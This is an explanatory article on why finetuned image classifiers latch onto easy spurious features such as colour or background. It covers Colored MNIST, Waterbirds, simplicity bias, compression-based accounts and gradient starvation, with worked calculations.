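# Spurious colour correlations in finetuning: why models learn easy non-causal features, and invariant risk minimisation as a remedy

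## What a spurious correlation is, and the coloured-digit task

In machine learning, a spurious correlation is a link between a property of the input and the correct answer that holds in the training data but may not hold in new data. An image classifier, the usual example, learns from images that people have labelled, for instance with the name of the animal in each picture. If most images with a given label also share a colour or a background, the model can reach high accuracy by detecting that colour or background, but it will make errors when the label no longer goes with it. In the survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) cite neural networks for recognising pneumonia that relied on metal tokens in chest X-rays from different hospitals instead of on signs of the disease. Researchers also study the subject under the names shortcut learning, dataset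 bias and group robustness.

This is a practical problem for anybody who finetunes a model, which means taking a pretrained model (a network already trained on a large general dataset) and training it further on a smaller dataset for a particular task. Ye and colleagues point out that several rules often fit a limited dataset equally well. In that case, the data alone do not determine which rule the model will learn.

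### Cows on grass, camels on sand

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard illustration of a spurious correlation, a thought experiment in which a neural network learns to tell cows from camels. Most of the cow pictures show green pasture and most of the camel pictures show desert, so the network can reduce its training error with a simple rule that labels green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. It then misclassifies an easy picture of a cow on a sandy beach.

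That network is imaginary, although *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) says that Beery, Van Horn and Perona trained it. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), Beery, Van Horn and Perona instead showed photographs of cows to ClarifAI, a commercial image classifier. It labelled a cow on an Alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its five most confident labels included "water", "beach" and "seashore", but no animal. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) mentions a network that could make the opposite error and label a lush, empty hillside as a herd of grazing sheep.

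Beery and colleagues also measured how a change of location affects classification errors. They used images from 20 camera traps (fixed cameras triggered by heat or motion) in the American Southwest. They took a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and trained it further on images from ten of the locations. The network then misclassified 19.06% of new images from those locations and 41.04% of images from nine locations not used in training. When they cropped each image to the animal, the errors fell to 8.14% and 19.56%, so the error rate still more than doubled at new locations. Lighting, camera type and viewing angle also change between locations, so these figures do not isolate reliance on the background. Isolating it requires a dataset in which the experimenter controls the correlation directly.

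### Ordinary training, environments and groups

A *spurious feature* is a property of the input that predicts the label in the training data without determining it, and that may stop predicting it later. The *core feature*, which many papers call "invariant", is the property meant to decide the label. For the cow, the grass is spurious and the animal's shape is core. The word "spurious" can mislead, because the correlation is real in the training set. Arjovsky and colleagues call a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past. That expectation has to come from knowledge of the task or from comparing data from several sources.

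Ordinary training involves no such comparison. Its formal name is *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM): pool all the data and adjust the model f until the average loss is as small as possible,

average loss = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where n is the number of training examples, xᵢ is an input, yᵢ is its label, and ℓ is a penalty that grows as the model's output gets further from the label. Nothing in this expression depends on where an example came from or on why a feature predicts its label. If grass lowers the average loss, ERM has no reason to avoid it.

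An *environment* is a batch of data collected under one set of conditions, within which the spurious correlation has a fixed strength. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of two countries, one where 80% of cow pictures show green pasture and another where 90% do. The difference is evidence that pasture is not part of what makes an animal a cow. Practitioners routinely pool and shuffle their data, which removes this evidence. The handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset, for example, originally came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST mixed the writers so that training and test images would resemble each other.

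A *distribution shift* is any difference between the data a model trains on and the data it meets later. In *Fishr*, Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2022) distinguish two kinds. In a diversity shift, the new data come from a related but distinct source, such as drawings when the model was trained on photographs. In a correlation shift, the relation between a feature and the label changes, as when pictures of cows begin to have beach backgrounds. They classify most commonly used real image benchmarks, including one made from camera-trap pictures, as mainly diversity shifts. A change in the relation between colour and the label is a correlation shift.

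Average accuracy can hide the damage from such a shift, so researchers usually also report *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019) divides the data into one group for each combination of label and spurious feature: cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. The majority groups are those in which the spurious feature agrees with the label, and the rest are minority groups. If 95% of each animal's pictures have the usual background, a model that uses only the background scores 95% on average and 0% on its worst group.

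### How Colored MNIST is built

Arjovsky and colleagues made a small artificial task in which every one of these quantities is known in advance. They called it Colored MNIST and introduced it to test invariant risk minimisation (IRM), their alternative to ERM. The raw material is MNIST, whose images are greyscale pictures of the digits 0 to 9. Each image goes through four steps:

1. Give the image a preliminary label: 0 if the digit is 0–4, and 1 if it is 5–9.
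2. Flip this label with probability 0.25. The result is the final label, the one that the model has to predict.
3. Copy the final label into a colour code, then flip the code with a probability that depends on the environment: 0.2 in the first training environment, 0.1 in the second, and 0.9 in the test environment.
4. Colour the digit red if the code is 1 and green if it is 0.

Red usually goes with label 1 in both training environments but with label 0 in the test environment. The digit's shape has the same relation to the label in all three.

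The order of steps 2 and 3 matters because the colour is a copy of the *final* label, after the random flips, so it carries information about those flips that the digit's shape does not. A model that reads every digit perfectly but ignores colour will still be wrong on a quarter of the images, regardless of its size or training time.

### Working out the best predictor by hand

Because the recipe fixes all the probabilities, we can calculate before any training what ERM should learn. Suppose the two training environments are the same size, as they are when Ahuja and colleagues divide the MNIST training images equally between them. Colour then disagrees with the label in 15% of the pooled data, the average of 20% and 10%, so it is right in 85%, compared with 75% for shape.

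To combine two such clues it is convenient to use log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of being right divided by the probability of being wrong. For colour this is ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73, and for shape it is ln(0.75/0.25) = 1.10. Once the label is fixed, the recipe picks the colour without regard to the digit, so the two pieces of evidence are independent and their log-odds add. With the two labels about equally common, the evidence for label 1 is

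±1.10 (shape) ± 1.73 (colour),

with a plus sign for a digit from 5 to 9 and a plus sign for red. A red 7 gives 1.10 + 1.73 = 2.83, or a 94% chance that the label is 1. A green 7 gives 1.10 − 1.73, which is about −0.6, or a 65% chance that the label is 0. Shape always loses this contest. It makes the predictor less confident when it conflicts with colour, but it never reverses the decision. The best predictor on the pooled data therefore gives the same answers as one that looks only at colour.

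Counting the possible cases shows what this costs when the colours change.

| Which clue matches the label | Share of pooled training data | Share of test data |
|---|---|---|
| Both colour and shape | 63.75% | 7.5% |
| Colour only | 21.25% | 2.5% |
| Shape only | 11.25% | 67.5% |
| Neither | 3.75% | 22.5% |

A predictor that follows colour is right in the first two rows, which make up 85% of the training data and 10% of the test data. One that follows shape is right in the first and third rows, which make up 75% of both. The colour predictor therefore does better in training but falls far below chance (50%) at test. Following colour scores 100% on the majority groups and 0% on the minority groups, while following shape scores 75% on every group.

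Colour predicts the label better than shape does in each training environment separately, as well as in the pooled data. Its log-odds are 1.39 in the first environment and 2.20 in the second, compared with 1.10 for shape. Someone who held out part of the training data to choose between a colour model and a shape model would therefore choose the colour model. Ramé and colleagues make the same point about using data from the training environments to select models on this task.

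### What trained networks do

Arjovsky and colleagues trained small fully connected networks with ERM and averaged the results of ten runs. Accuracy was 87.4% in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment, close to the predicted 85% and 10%.

No rule based on shape and colour can be right on more than 85% of fresh data from the training environments, so the network's extra 2.4 points in training most likely come from fitting the accidental labels of individual images. The extra seven points at test suggest that the network follows shape in some of the cases where shape and colour conflict. Test accuracy rises by 0.65 points for each percentage point of conflicts in which the network follows shape, so a score of 17.1% would correspond to following shape in about 11% of conflicts, ignoring errors in reading the digits. Ramé and colleagues repeated the experiment and got 86.4%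 in training and 14.0% at test. They describe the network as predicting by colour and using shape only slightly.

That description fits the network's answers on coloured digits, but it understates what the network has learned. When Ramé and colleagues tested the same ERM networks on digits without colour, accuracy was 71.0%, so the networks could recognise digits by shape quite well. They had given colour more weight, much as the log-odds calculation implies they should, and colour overrode shape wherever it was present.

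Arjovsky's group also trained a comparison model with ERM on greyscale versions of the images. It scored 73.5% in training and 73.0% at test, just under the 75% ceiling. So a network of this kind can learn the digits' shapes with ERM when the colour is removed.

### When colour is the better predictor, and when it is not

ERM works correctly on Colored MNIST. It minimises the average error on the training data, where colour predicts the label more accurately than shape by ten percentage points. Getting the model to use shape requires giving the training procedure information that the pooled data do not contain, such as which environment each example came from.

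Many real tasks are unlike this. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes tasks by how much the core features reveal about the label. In the original Colored MNIST, they are only *partially informative*, because someone who knows the digit can still improve their guess by looking at the colour. In most hand-labelled datasets, the core features are *fully informative*. An annotator writes "cow" because of the animal, so once the animal's shape is known, the grass adds no information about the label. There are exceptions, such as when a picture is so blurred that the annotator guesses from the background.

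In the fully informative case, shape is right every time, so its log-odds are infinite and no finite evidence from colour can outweigh it. A predictor that follows colour when the two conflict is therefore making an avoidable mistake, even when judged only by average training error.

Most of ERM's collapse on Colored MNIST is due to the label flips. When Ramé and colleagues removed them, so that the digit fully determined the label, but kept the colours, ERM reached 99.0% in training and 91.8% at test. The misleading colours still did some harm, since the same networks scored about three points higher, 95.0%, on test digits without colour. The original task is thus a poor guide to how badly ERM will do on clean labels, and ERM's 17.1% on it is better read as a consequence of the task's design than as a typical result.

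A colour correlation can also arise without label noise. In their 2020 paper, Ahuja and colleagues built a version of the task that creates the correlation by selecting images after colouring each digit at random. In one training environment, they kept an image with probability 0.9 if its colour matched its label and 0.1 if it did not. In the other, the probabilities were 0.8 and 0.2. Colour and label are strongly correlated in the resulting dataset, although colour adds no information about the label beyond what the digit gives. This is closer to the cows and camels, where photographers happened to take most of their pictures in the usual places.

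Arjovsky and colleagues expected ERM to have a good chance in such cases, since a model with no errors in any environment exists and low training error is a step towards it, though they thought it might need data from a great many environments. Later evidence is less encouraging. In *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) processed digit images so that a straight boundary on shape alone could separate the two classes perfectly, and added one extra input with two possible values to represent the background colour. They then fitted a max-margin classifier, a linear model whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. The classifier used the background even though shape was enough, and its accuracy on test data with the link between background and label reversed fell steadily as they strengthened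 that link in the training data.

The same thing happens to finetuned networks on photographs, and here the standard examples are two datasets that Sagawa and colleagues used. Waterbirds, which they built themselves, consists of bird photographs cut out and pasted onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and in training 95% of each kind appear on the matching background, water or land; of the 4,795 training images, only 56 show a waterbird on land. CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits in which the model has to tell blond hair from dark and gender is the spurious feature, with 1,387 blond men among 162,770 training images. (Colour is the core feature in this one.)

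Sagawa and colleagues finetuned a ResNet50, a standard pretrained image network, on each dataset with ERM. Average test accuracy was 97.3% on Waterbirds and 94.8% on CelebA, but worst-group test accuracy was 60.0% on Waterbirds and 41.1% on CelebA. On the training images, accuracy was at least 99.9% even in the worst group. The Waterbirds network had fitted the few training images of waterbirds on land without learning a rule that worked reliably on new ones.

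Both datasets remain in use. A 2025 paper, *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, reports worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA and a coloured version of MNIST. It also includes a version of Waterbirds with corrected labels. "Fully informative" is only an approximation for real data, because some of the labels are wrong. The 37-point gap between average and worst-group accuracy must come from how networks learn. A few wrong labels would hardly explain it, and neither does the log-odds argument, since the bird determines the label without the background. One candidate explanation is *simplicity bias*, the tendency of trained networks to rely on the simplest feature that fits the data.

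## What makes colour easier to learn than shape

Neural networks trained on images tend to classify by colour even when shape predicts the label just as well. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, using drawings of squares, triangles and ellipses. In the training images, colour, scale, shape and orientation always changed together, so each alone predicted the label perfectly. In the test images the four varied separately, so a network's answers showed which property it had used.

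They trained a plain feedforward network, a small ResNet and a vision transformer, ten times each. All three relied on colour far more than on anything else. For the feedforward network and the transformer, scoring their answers by any other property gave 33.3% accuracy, which is chance with three classes. When the researchers left colour out, the models relied most on scale.

Colour and shape predicted the label equally well here, so the log-odds calculation for Colored MNIST, where colour was the better predictor, does not explain this result. The difference must come from how easily a network can use each property.

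### What "simple" means

Most researchers accept that networks have a simplicity bias, but they disagree about what makes a feature simple. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) collects the rival definitions. A feature may count as simple if the boundary between the classes needs few straight pieces, if the output changes slowly as the input changes, if a model with few parameters can learn it, or if a linear classifier can read it from an untrained network. Another definition uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes the feature. Paren expects these measures to agree usually, since each reflects how much information it takes to describe the feature.

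They plausibly agree for coloured digits. A network can tell red from green just by comparing the total brightness of two colour channels, but to tell 0–4 from 5–9 by shape, it has to group five different shapes into each class.

Scimeca and colleagues also suggest why networks favour properties with short descriptions. Many parameter settings fit the same training data, and far more of them compute a simple function than a complex one, so training is more likely to end at a simple one. In their experiments, the order in which networks favoured the properties correlated well with estimates of Kolmogorov complexity.

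### Networks that use only the simplest feature

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested the extent of simplicity bias. They defined simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary between classes, and built datasets in which every feature was a single number. For the simple feature, positive examples lay on one side of zero and negative ones on the other, so one cut separated them. For a complex feature, the two classes alternated in five bands along the number line, so separating them took four cuts. Each feature alone was enough to classify every example.

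To find out which features a trained network used, they replaced a feature's value in each test example with the value from another randomly chosen example, leaving the rest of the input alone. This kept the feature's usual range of values but removed any information it carried about the label. If accuracy fell to chance, the network depended on that feature, and if accuracy didn't change, the network was ignoring it.

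The networks' accuracy fell to chance when the simple feature was randomised, but randomising all the complex features at once changed neither their accuracy nor their confidence, even with 249 complex features and only one simple one. Networks trained without the simple feature reached 100% accuracy using the complex ones, so the cause was not a lack of capacity or data.

The same thing happened with images. To build the MNIST-CIFAR dataset, Shah and colleagues placed handwritten digits from MNIST above photographs from CIFAR, pairing a 0 with a car in one class and a 1 with a truck in the other. Four standard image networks trained on these pairs used only the digit, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

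In a further test, the simple feature carried no information in 10% of the examples, which limited it to 95% accuracy, while every complex feature still allowed 100%. The networks still relied on the simple feature and scored about 95% on new data. Combining several networks did not solve the problem, and neither did adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to mislead it.

Later work suggests that such complete reliance depends partly on the training method. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with Adam. SGD is the basic method for adjusting a network's parameters, and Adam is a widely used variant that scales the step for each parameter separately. Networks trained with Adam made better use of the photographs in MNIST-CIFAR than those trained with SGD, and had higher worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds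 and CelebA. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) also reports networks that use the photographs, found with a method that treats the top-ranked spectral components as the most important features.

### Predictivity and availability

The test with the noisy simple feature involves both *predictivity*, which is how reliably a feature indicates the label in the training data, and *availability*, which is how easily a network can extract and use the feature. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) varied the two independently in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*.

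They started from two hidden numbers, one for the core feature and one for the shortcut. The sign of the core number matched the label in 90% of examples, and they made the shortcut equally or less predictive. They then embedded both numbers in an input of 100 values. They made a feature more available by multiplying its contribution by a larger factor (amplification). They made it less available by passing it through layers of a random network (nesting), so that a model had to undo a more complicated transformation to recover it.

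Some reliance on the shortcut is reasonable because it carries information about the label. Hermann and colleagues therefore calculated how much the statistically best classifier would rely on it, and counted only reliance beyond that as *shortcut bias*. When the features were equally predictive, networks relied more on the more available one. With enough amplification, they relied more on that feature even when it was less predictive. In one setting that produced a bias, the shortcut had 85% predictivity and 64 times the amplification of the core feature.

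Deeper networks had a larger bias on the same data. Networks with only linear layers were nearly unbiased, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce a bias.

In images, making a feature larger can have the same effect as amplifying it. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square, each with a colour that partly predicted the label, and made one shape larger. A ResNet-18 relied too heavily on the larger shape, even when its colour was the less reliable predictor. This may explain why backgrounds, which usually cover more of a picture than the animal does, are such common shortcuts. On Waterbirds, accuracy on birds against the "wrong" background rose when the researchers enlarged the bird, removed patches of background or made the background grey. The last result indicates that the networks rely partly on background colour.

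### Availability and the neural tangent kernel

A more mathematical account of availability uses the *neural tangent kernel*, which measures how much a small training step on one input changes the network's output for another. For a linear network, the kernel is proportional to the dot product of the two images, which is calculated by multiplying matching pixel values and adding the results.

A pure red digit and a pure green digit on black backgrounds share no lit colour channel, so their dot product is zero whatever their shapes. Two red digits have a positive dot product if their strokes overlap. A training step on one red digit therefore changes the output for other red digits but not for green ones, which makes a colour rule easy to learn.

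The kernel also determines how fast a network learns each pattern of outputs. The kernel splits into basic patterns, called eigenfunctions, each with an eigenvalue λ. In the simplest version of the theory, with a very wide network and a squared-error loss, the remaining error along a pattern shrinks in proportion to e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate and t is training time, so the network learns patterns with large eigenvalues first.

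Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, turned this into a measure of availability. They calculate how closely the labels a feature would assign to the training images align with the patterns that have large eigenvalues. On a version of Colored MNIST in which colour agreed with the digit class 95% of the time, colour scored about 0.098 higher than the true label after 1,000 training steps, with a spread of 0.013 over five runs. On Waterbirds the average gap was only 0.015, with a spread of 0.045, so a single measurement on photographs may not be reliable.

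Their theory also shows that availability and predictivity are hard to separate outside artificial data. In a linear network, the eigenvalue for a group of similar images grows with the group's share of the training set. If colour and label agree in the majority group, the group's size alone therefore makes colour easier to learn. Lim and colleagues confirmed in an experiment that availability rose as they strengthened the correlation.

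Hermann and colleagues used the same kernel to derive how a feature's amplification trades off against its predictivity. For a wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, the output is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product a × μ, where a is the feature's amplification and μ rises with its predictivity. The value of μ is 1.28 for a feature that is right 90% of the time and 1.04 for one that is right 85% of the time, so the less predictive feature needs only about 1.24 times the amplification to have the greater influence. The formula depends on several approximations, and it gives the direction of the bias but not its practical size. For linear networks, they found no bias towards the more available feature using the same analysis.

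### Predicting the choice before training

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tested a low-compute way to estimate availability before training. They passed images of coloured, textured shapes through an untrained network, kept its parameters fixed, and trained a linear classifier on its internal activations to identify each property. In both networks they tried, the classifier identified colour perfectly, shape less accurately, and texture least accurately. They then trained the networks on data in which two properties each predicted the label perfectly. The trained networks represented colour more strongly than shape, and shape more strongly than texture, the same order as in the untrained networks.

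Anyone finetuning a model should run this test on the pretrained version, because pretraining can reverse which feature is easier to learn. Lim and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to tell cats from dogs when 95% of the cats and 5% of the dogs were dark. When training started from random parameters, the network relied on colour. When it started from a model pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many cats and dogs, the network relied more on the animal, and the true label had the higher availability score. Similarly, Ritter, Barrett and Santoro (2017) found in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* that ImageNet-trained models built to learn a category from one example grouped objects by shape rather than colour. The strength of this tendency varied greatly between copies of a model that differed only in random seed.

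Such predictions from the untrained network and the data are also limited, because the outcome depends on the training method. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) added to each handwritten digit one bright pixel whose position indicated the label. On the same data, the network relied more on the digit when trained with SGD and more on the pixel when trained with Muon, a newer and faster method. But when they made the pixel bright enough, the Muon network became better than the SGD network at reading digits without the pixel.

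### The compression account

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) addresses a question left open above, how the choice depends on the amount of data, by treating learning as data compression. The task is to send someone the labels of N images that they already have, using as few bits as possible. One way is to send a predictive model first and then only the information needed to correct its predictions. Sending a label takes −log₂ p bits if the model gave it probability p, so a confident correct prediction takes almost no bits and a 50:50 guess takes one.

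Some of that cost is unavoidable if the labels are noisy. Leaving it out, because it is the same for every model, gives

total cost = description length of the model + N × excess prediction cost.

The excess prediction cost is the average number of extra bits per label compared with the best possible prediction from the whole image. Marty and colleagues propose that a trained network behaves roughly like the model with the lowest total cost.

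Now compare a model that uses only colour with one that uses only shape. Let their description lengths be L_colour and L_shape, and their excess costs per label D_colour and D_shape. The totals are equal when

L_colour + N × D_colour = L_shape + N × D_shape,

and solving for N gives the crossover sample size

N* = (L_shape − L_colour) / (D_colour − D_shape).

Below N*, the colour model gives the shorter total description, because it takes fewer bits to describe than the shape model and this saving exceeds the bits needed to encode its errors. Above N*, the errors take more bits than the simpler model saves, so the shape model gives the shorter total.

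Suppose, with invented numbers, that the colour model takes 100 bits to describe and the shape model takes 2,100. Suppose also that shape completely determines the label, so D_shape is zero. The colour model's excess code length then depends only on how often colour predicts the label correctly.

| How often colour is right | Excess cost of the colour model per label | Crossover sample size |
|---|---|---|
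| 75% | 0.81 bits | about 2,500 |
| 90% | 0.47 bits | about 4,300 |
| 99% | 0.08 bits | about 25,000 |

When colour predicts the label 90% of the time, encoding the labels of 1,000 images takes about 570 bits with the colour model and 2,100 with the shape model. For 10,000 images, the colour model needs about 4,800 bits, while the shape model still needs 2,100.

The same reasoning may explain the noisy feature in the experiment by Shah and colleagues. That feature left 10% of labels undetermined, which adds about 0.1 bits per example to the description length. The complex features would then give a shorter total description only when the number of training examples exceeded about ten times the extra bits needed to describe those features. A training set could therefore be large enough for a model to learn the complex features on their own, but too small for them to replace the simple one.

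### Two thresholds for the amount of data

Marty and colleagues tested the account on a modified Colored MNIST with two environments that had opposite colour rules. In the first experiment, no labels were flipped and 75% of the images came from one environment, so that environment's colour rule gave the correct label 75% of the time. Small networks trained from scratch relied on colour when the training set was small and on shape when it was large.

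The second experiment added a *watermark*, a column of black and white pixels at the edge of the image. Each environment had its own set of 50 watermark patterns. The environments were now the same size, so colour alone did not predict the label, and random label flips limited shape to 85% accuracy. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could identify an image's environment and therefore which colour rule applied. Watermark and colour together then predicted every label, including the flipped ones. As predicted, networks relied on shape at intermediate sample sizes and switched to the watermark at large ones.

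The account therefore implies two thresholds in the amount of training data. Below the lower one, there is too little data to justify the shape model's description length, so the simple shortcut has a shorter total description. Above the upper one, there is enough data to justify a complex model that exploits details of the training environments and may fail in a new one. Ordinary training favours the core feature only between the two thresholds. The upper threshold exists only if the environment-specific cues predict the label better than the core feature does, as they did here because of the label flips.

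Across many versions of the task, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. Networks switched to shape earlier when colour was less reliable, and a larger set of watermarks delayed the switch away from shape. The correlation is less surprising given how the researchers estimated description length. They trained networks on increasingly large samples in which only one feature was informative, and added up the excess prediction errors. A feature has a short description if a network learns it from few examples. The experiment shows that how quickly a network learns each feature alone predicts which one it will use when both are present, but the estimate requires training many networks.

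The theory also compares models that each use a separate set of features, so it predicts sudden switches between them. Real networks switched gradually and used a mixture of features near the crossover. All the tests used small networks on simple images, and Marty and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that pretraining shortens the description of the robust model.

### When more data helps

The formula for N* gives a positive answer only if predicting from shape takes fewer excess bits per label than predicting from colour. In the original Colored MNIST it takes more, because the pooled training data needs 0.61 bits per label when predicting from colour alone and 0.81 from shape alone. The colour model also has a shorter description, so its total is smaller than the shape model's at every sample size. With enough data, a model that combines both clues has the smallest total, at 0.51 bits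 per label, but it gives the same answers as the colour model. More data of the same kind helps only where shape is the better predictor.

Where shape is better, changing the mix of data may help more than adding more of the same. In the invented example, adding images with unusual colours until colour predicts the correct label 90% of the time instead of 99% lowers the crossover from about 25,000 images to about 4,300.

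A model given more data also needs enough training steps to learn from it. Paren trained small transformers to detect whether a hidden subset of 18 bits contained an odd number of ones, a deliberately hard feature. With 10,000 training steps, accuracy on new examples was 75.7% for transformers trained on 8,000 examples but only 50.1%, or chance, for those trained on 80,000. When Paren increased the steps in proportion to the data, the transformers trained on 80,000 examples reached 100%.

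Given two features that differed in difficulty and predictivity, transformers and simpler feedforward networks always used the better predictor once they had at least 80,000 examples, with the transformers' training time scaled in this way. This did not hold for a harder task with five easy features, each right 60% of the time, and one difficult feature that was always right. On that task, an unlimited supply of new examples improved the feedforward networks, but the transformers often did worse and failed to learn the difficult feature when it was very complex.

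## How an easy feature holds back the others during training

The compression account compares finished models by their total description length, but it does not describe how training arrives at one. With the usual classification loss, gradient descent takes smaller steps as the network gets better at classifying the training examples. A network that has already learned colour therefore learns shape more slowly than it would have otherwise.

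### Gradient starvation

Write the two labels as y = +1 and y = −1, and let the sign of the network's output f(x) be its prediction. The *margin* of an example is m = y × f(x). It is positive when the prediction is right, and it grows with the network's confidence. The logistic loss, which is the two-class form of the standard cross-entropy loss, is ln(1 + e^(−m)). One step of gradient descent on this loss changes the weights by

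η × average of [σ(−m) × y × ∇f(x)],

where η is the learning rate, ∇f(x) is the direction in which changing the weights raises the output fastest, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The factor σ(−m) determines how much each example contributes.

| Margin of the example | Factor σ(−m) |
|---|---|
| −4 (confidently wrong) | 0.98 |
| −2 | 0.88 |
| 0 (undecided) | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.12 |
| 4 (confidently right) | 0.02 |

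Suppose the network has learned only colour, and colour gives a red 7 with label +1 a margin of 4. The network could still learn something from the shape of that 7, but the image now contributes less than a twentieth as much to the gradient as it did at the start. The factor that shrinks its contribution depends only on the size of the margin, not on which feature produced it.

Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, demonstrated the effect by training a network with 500 hidden units to classify points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the two classes, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. They then shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could just separate the classes. The network now used only the horizontal coordinate, although its boundary passed very close to some of the points. Training for longer or using Adam,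 dropout or weight decay (a penalty on large weights) did not restore the curved boundary.

"Gradient Starvation: A Learning Proclivity in Neural Networks" says that feature A starves feature B if making A stronger in the data reduces the network's response to B at the end of training. The paper proves that the stronger of two features starves the weaker one when the same examples contain both. The proof covers only two features and a network wide enough to behave almost like a linear model of its parameters. A "feature" here is a direction defined by the neural tangent kernel, which need not match anything a person would call colour or shape.

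Starvation is not always harmful. If colour still predicts the label in new data, ignoring weaker features may prevent overfitting. Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the harmful case with a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network can reach zero training loss by reading the arrows. In their view, learning the arrows is a problem only because the network then has no training signal left for learning chess.

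If shrinking gradients are the cause, keeping the margins small should help. Pezeshki and colleagues tried this with *spectral decoupling*, which replaces weight decay with a penalty on the square of the network's output. On CelebA, a variant with four settings to tune raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2%. On Colored MNIST, spectral decoupling reached 68.4% test accuracy, compared with 23.7% for ERM.

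The Colored MNIST result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the settings of every method were tuned on the test environment, as the paper acknowledges. The penalised network scored only 70.0% in training, where colour alone gives 85%, so nobody choosing by training accuracy would have picked it. It also still used colour. On blank images that showed only the misleading colour, it and the ERM network were both right 9.4% of the time. But it was less confident in these answers than the ERM network, which was almost certain, so shape could outweigh colour when a digit was present.

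### Two skews that arise even when shape is easy

Gradient starvation explains how a feature that leads the others during training keeps its lead. Colour often gains this lead because of simplicity bias, but Nagarajan and colleagues showed that colour can gain influence without being simpler than shape. In their digit task, a straight boundary on shape was enough to separate the classes.

The simplest task of this kind has one number for shape, which always equals the label, and one for colour, which is +1 or −1 and usually equals the label. The data then lie at the four corners of a square, and the max-margin classifier separates them with a line that depends only on shape, however strong the colour correlation is. But on the digits, the same kind of classifier used colour. Nagarajan and colleagues traced the difference to two properties of the training data.

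**The geometric skew.** A max-margin classifier can also be described as the one whose weight vector has the smallest norm, or length, that still gives every training example a margin of at least 1. Nagarajan and colleagues found that the norm needed to classify digits and CIFAR-10 photographs by shape grows with the number of training examples. They did not prove why, but suspect that larger samples contain more of the rare, difficult cases.

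A small minority group can therefore be fitted by shape with a small norm, which makes a shortcut possible. Suppose, for illustration, that classifying all the images by shape needs a norm of 10, and classifying only the minority needs a norm of 2. A colour weight of 1 gives the whole majority a margin of 1. On the minority, colour contributes −1, so shape has to contribute 2 to reach the same margin. This means doubling the minority solution, which brings its norm to 4. The combined norm is √(1² + 4²), or about 4.1, assuming that the minority solution does not put any majority image on the wrong side, which was roughly true in their data. The max-margin classifier must have a norm no larger than this, so it cannot rely on shape alone, which would need a norm of 10.

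The weight on colour approaches 1 as the minority shrinks. Reversing an image's colour then lowers its margin by 2, enough to turn a margin of 1 into −1. As the groups become equally hard to fit, the weight falls towards zero.

The same geometry can reduce accuracy even when colour does not predict the label. Nagarajan and colleagues tinted training photographs of cats and dogs so that about 99.9% were bluish and the rest greenish, regardless of the animal. When every test image was greenish, a ResNet's accuracy dropped by at least 20 percentage points. They argue that subtracting the green channel from the blue one leaves a picture of the animal, with light and dark reversed in the greenish images. A network can classify from this difference and be wrong only on the roughly 20 greenish training images, which it can fit separately. The drop was smaller when 10% of the training images were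 greenish. Checking whether colour correlates with the label would not have revealed this problem.

**The statistical skew.** The four-corner data have no geometric skew, and gradient descent on them should eventually reach the classifier that ignores colour. It does so extremely slowly. Let p be the share of examples in which colour agrees with the label, and let training start from zero weights. For the exponential loss e^(−m), which behaves much like the logistic loss, Nagarajan and colleagues solved the training exactly. After training time t,

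w_shape + w_colour = ln(1 + 2pt),

w_shape − w_colour = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t).

The weight on colour rises towards ½ ln(p/(1 − p)) and never falls. Colour's relative influence declines only because the weight on shape keeps growing with the logarithm of time.

| Training time t | Colour weight ÷ shape weight, p = 95% | Colour weight ÷ shape weight, p = 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
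| 10,000 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

The problem arises in the early steps, when all the margins are near zero. Every example then counts about equally, so the majority outweighs the minority on colour. Later steps could correct this, but by then the gradients have shrunk. The classifier still labels all four points correctly, because the shape weight is always larger than the colour weight. The leftover colour weight can cause errors when colour is stronger in new data than in training. At time 100 and p = 95%, errors begin when colour is about 2.7 times as strong.

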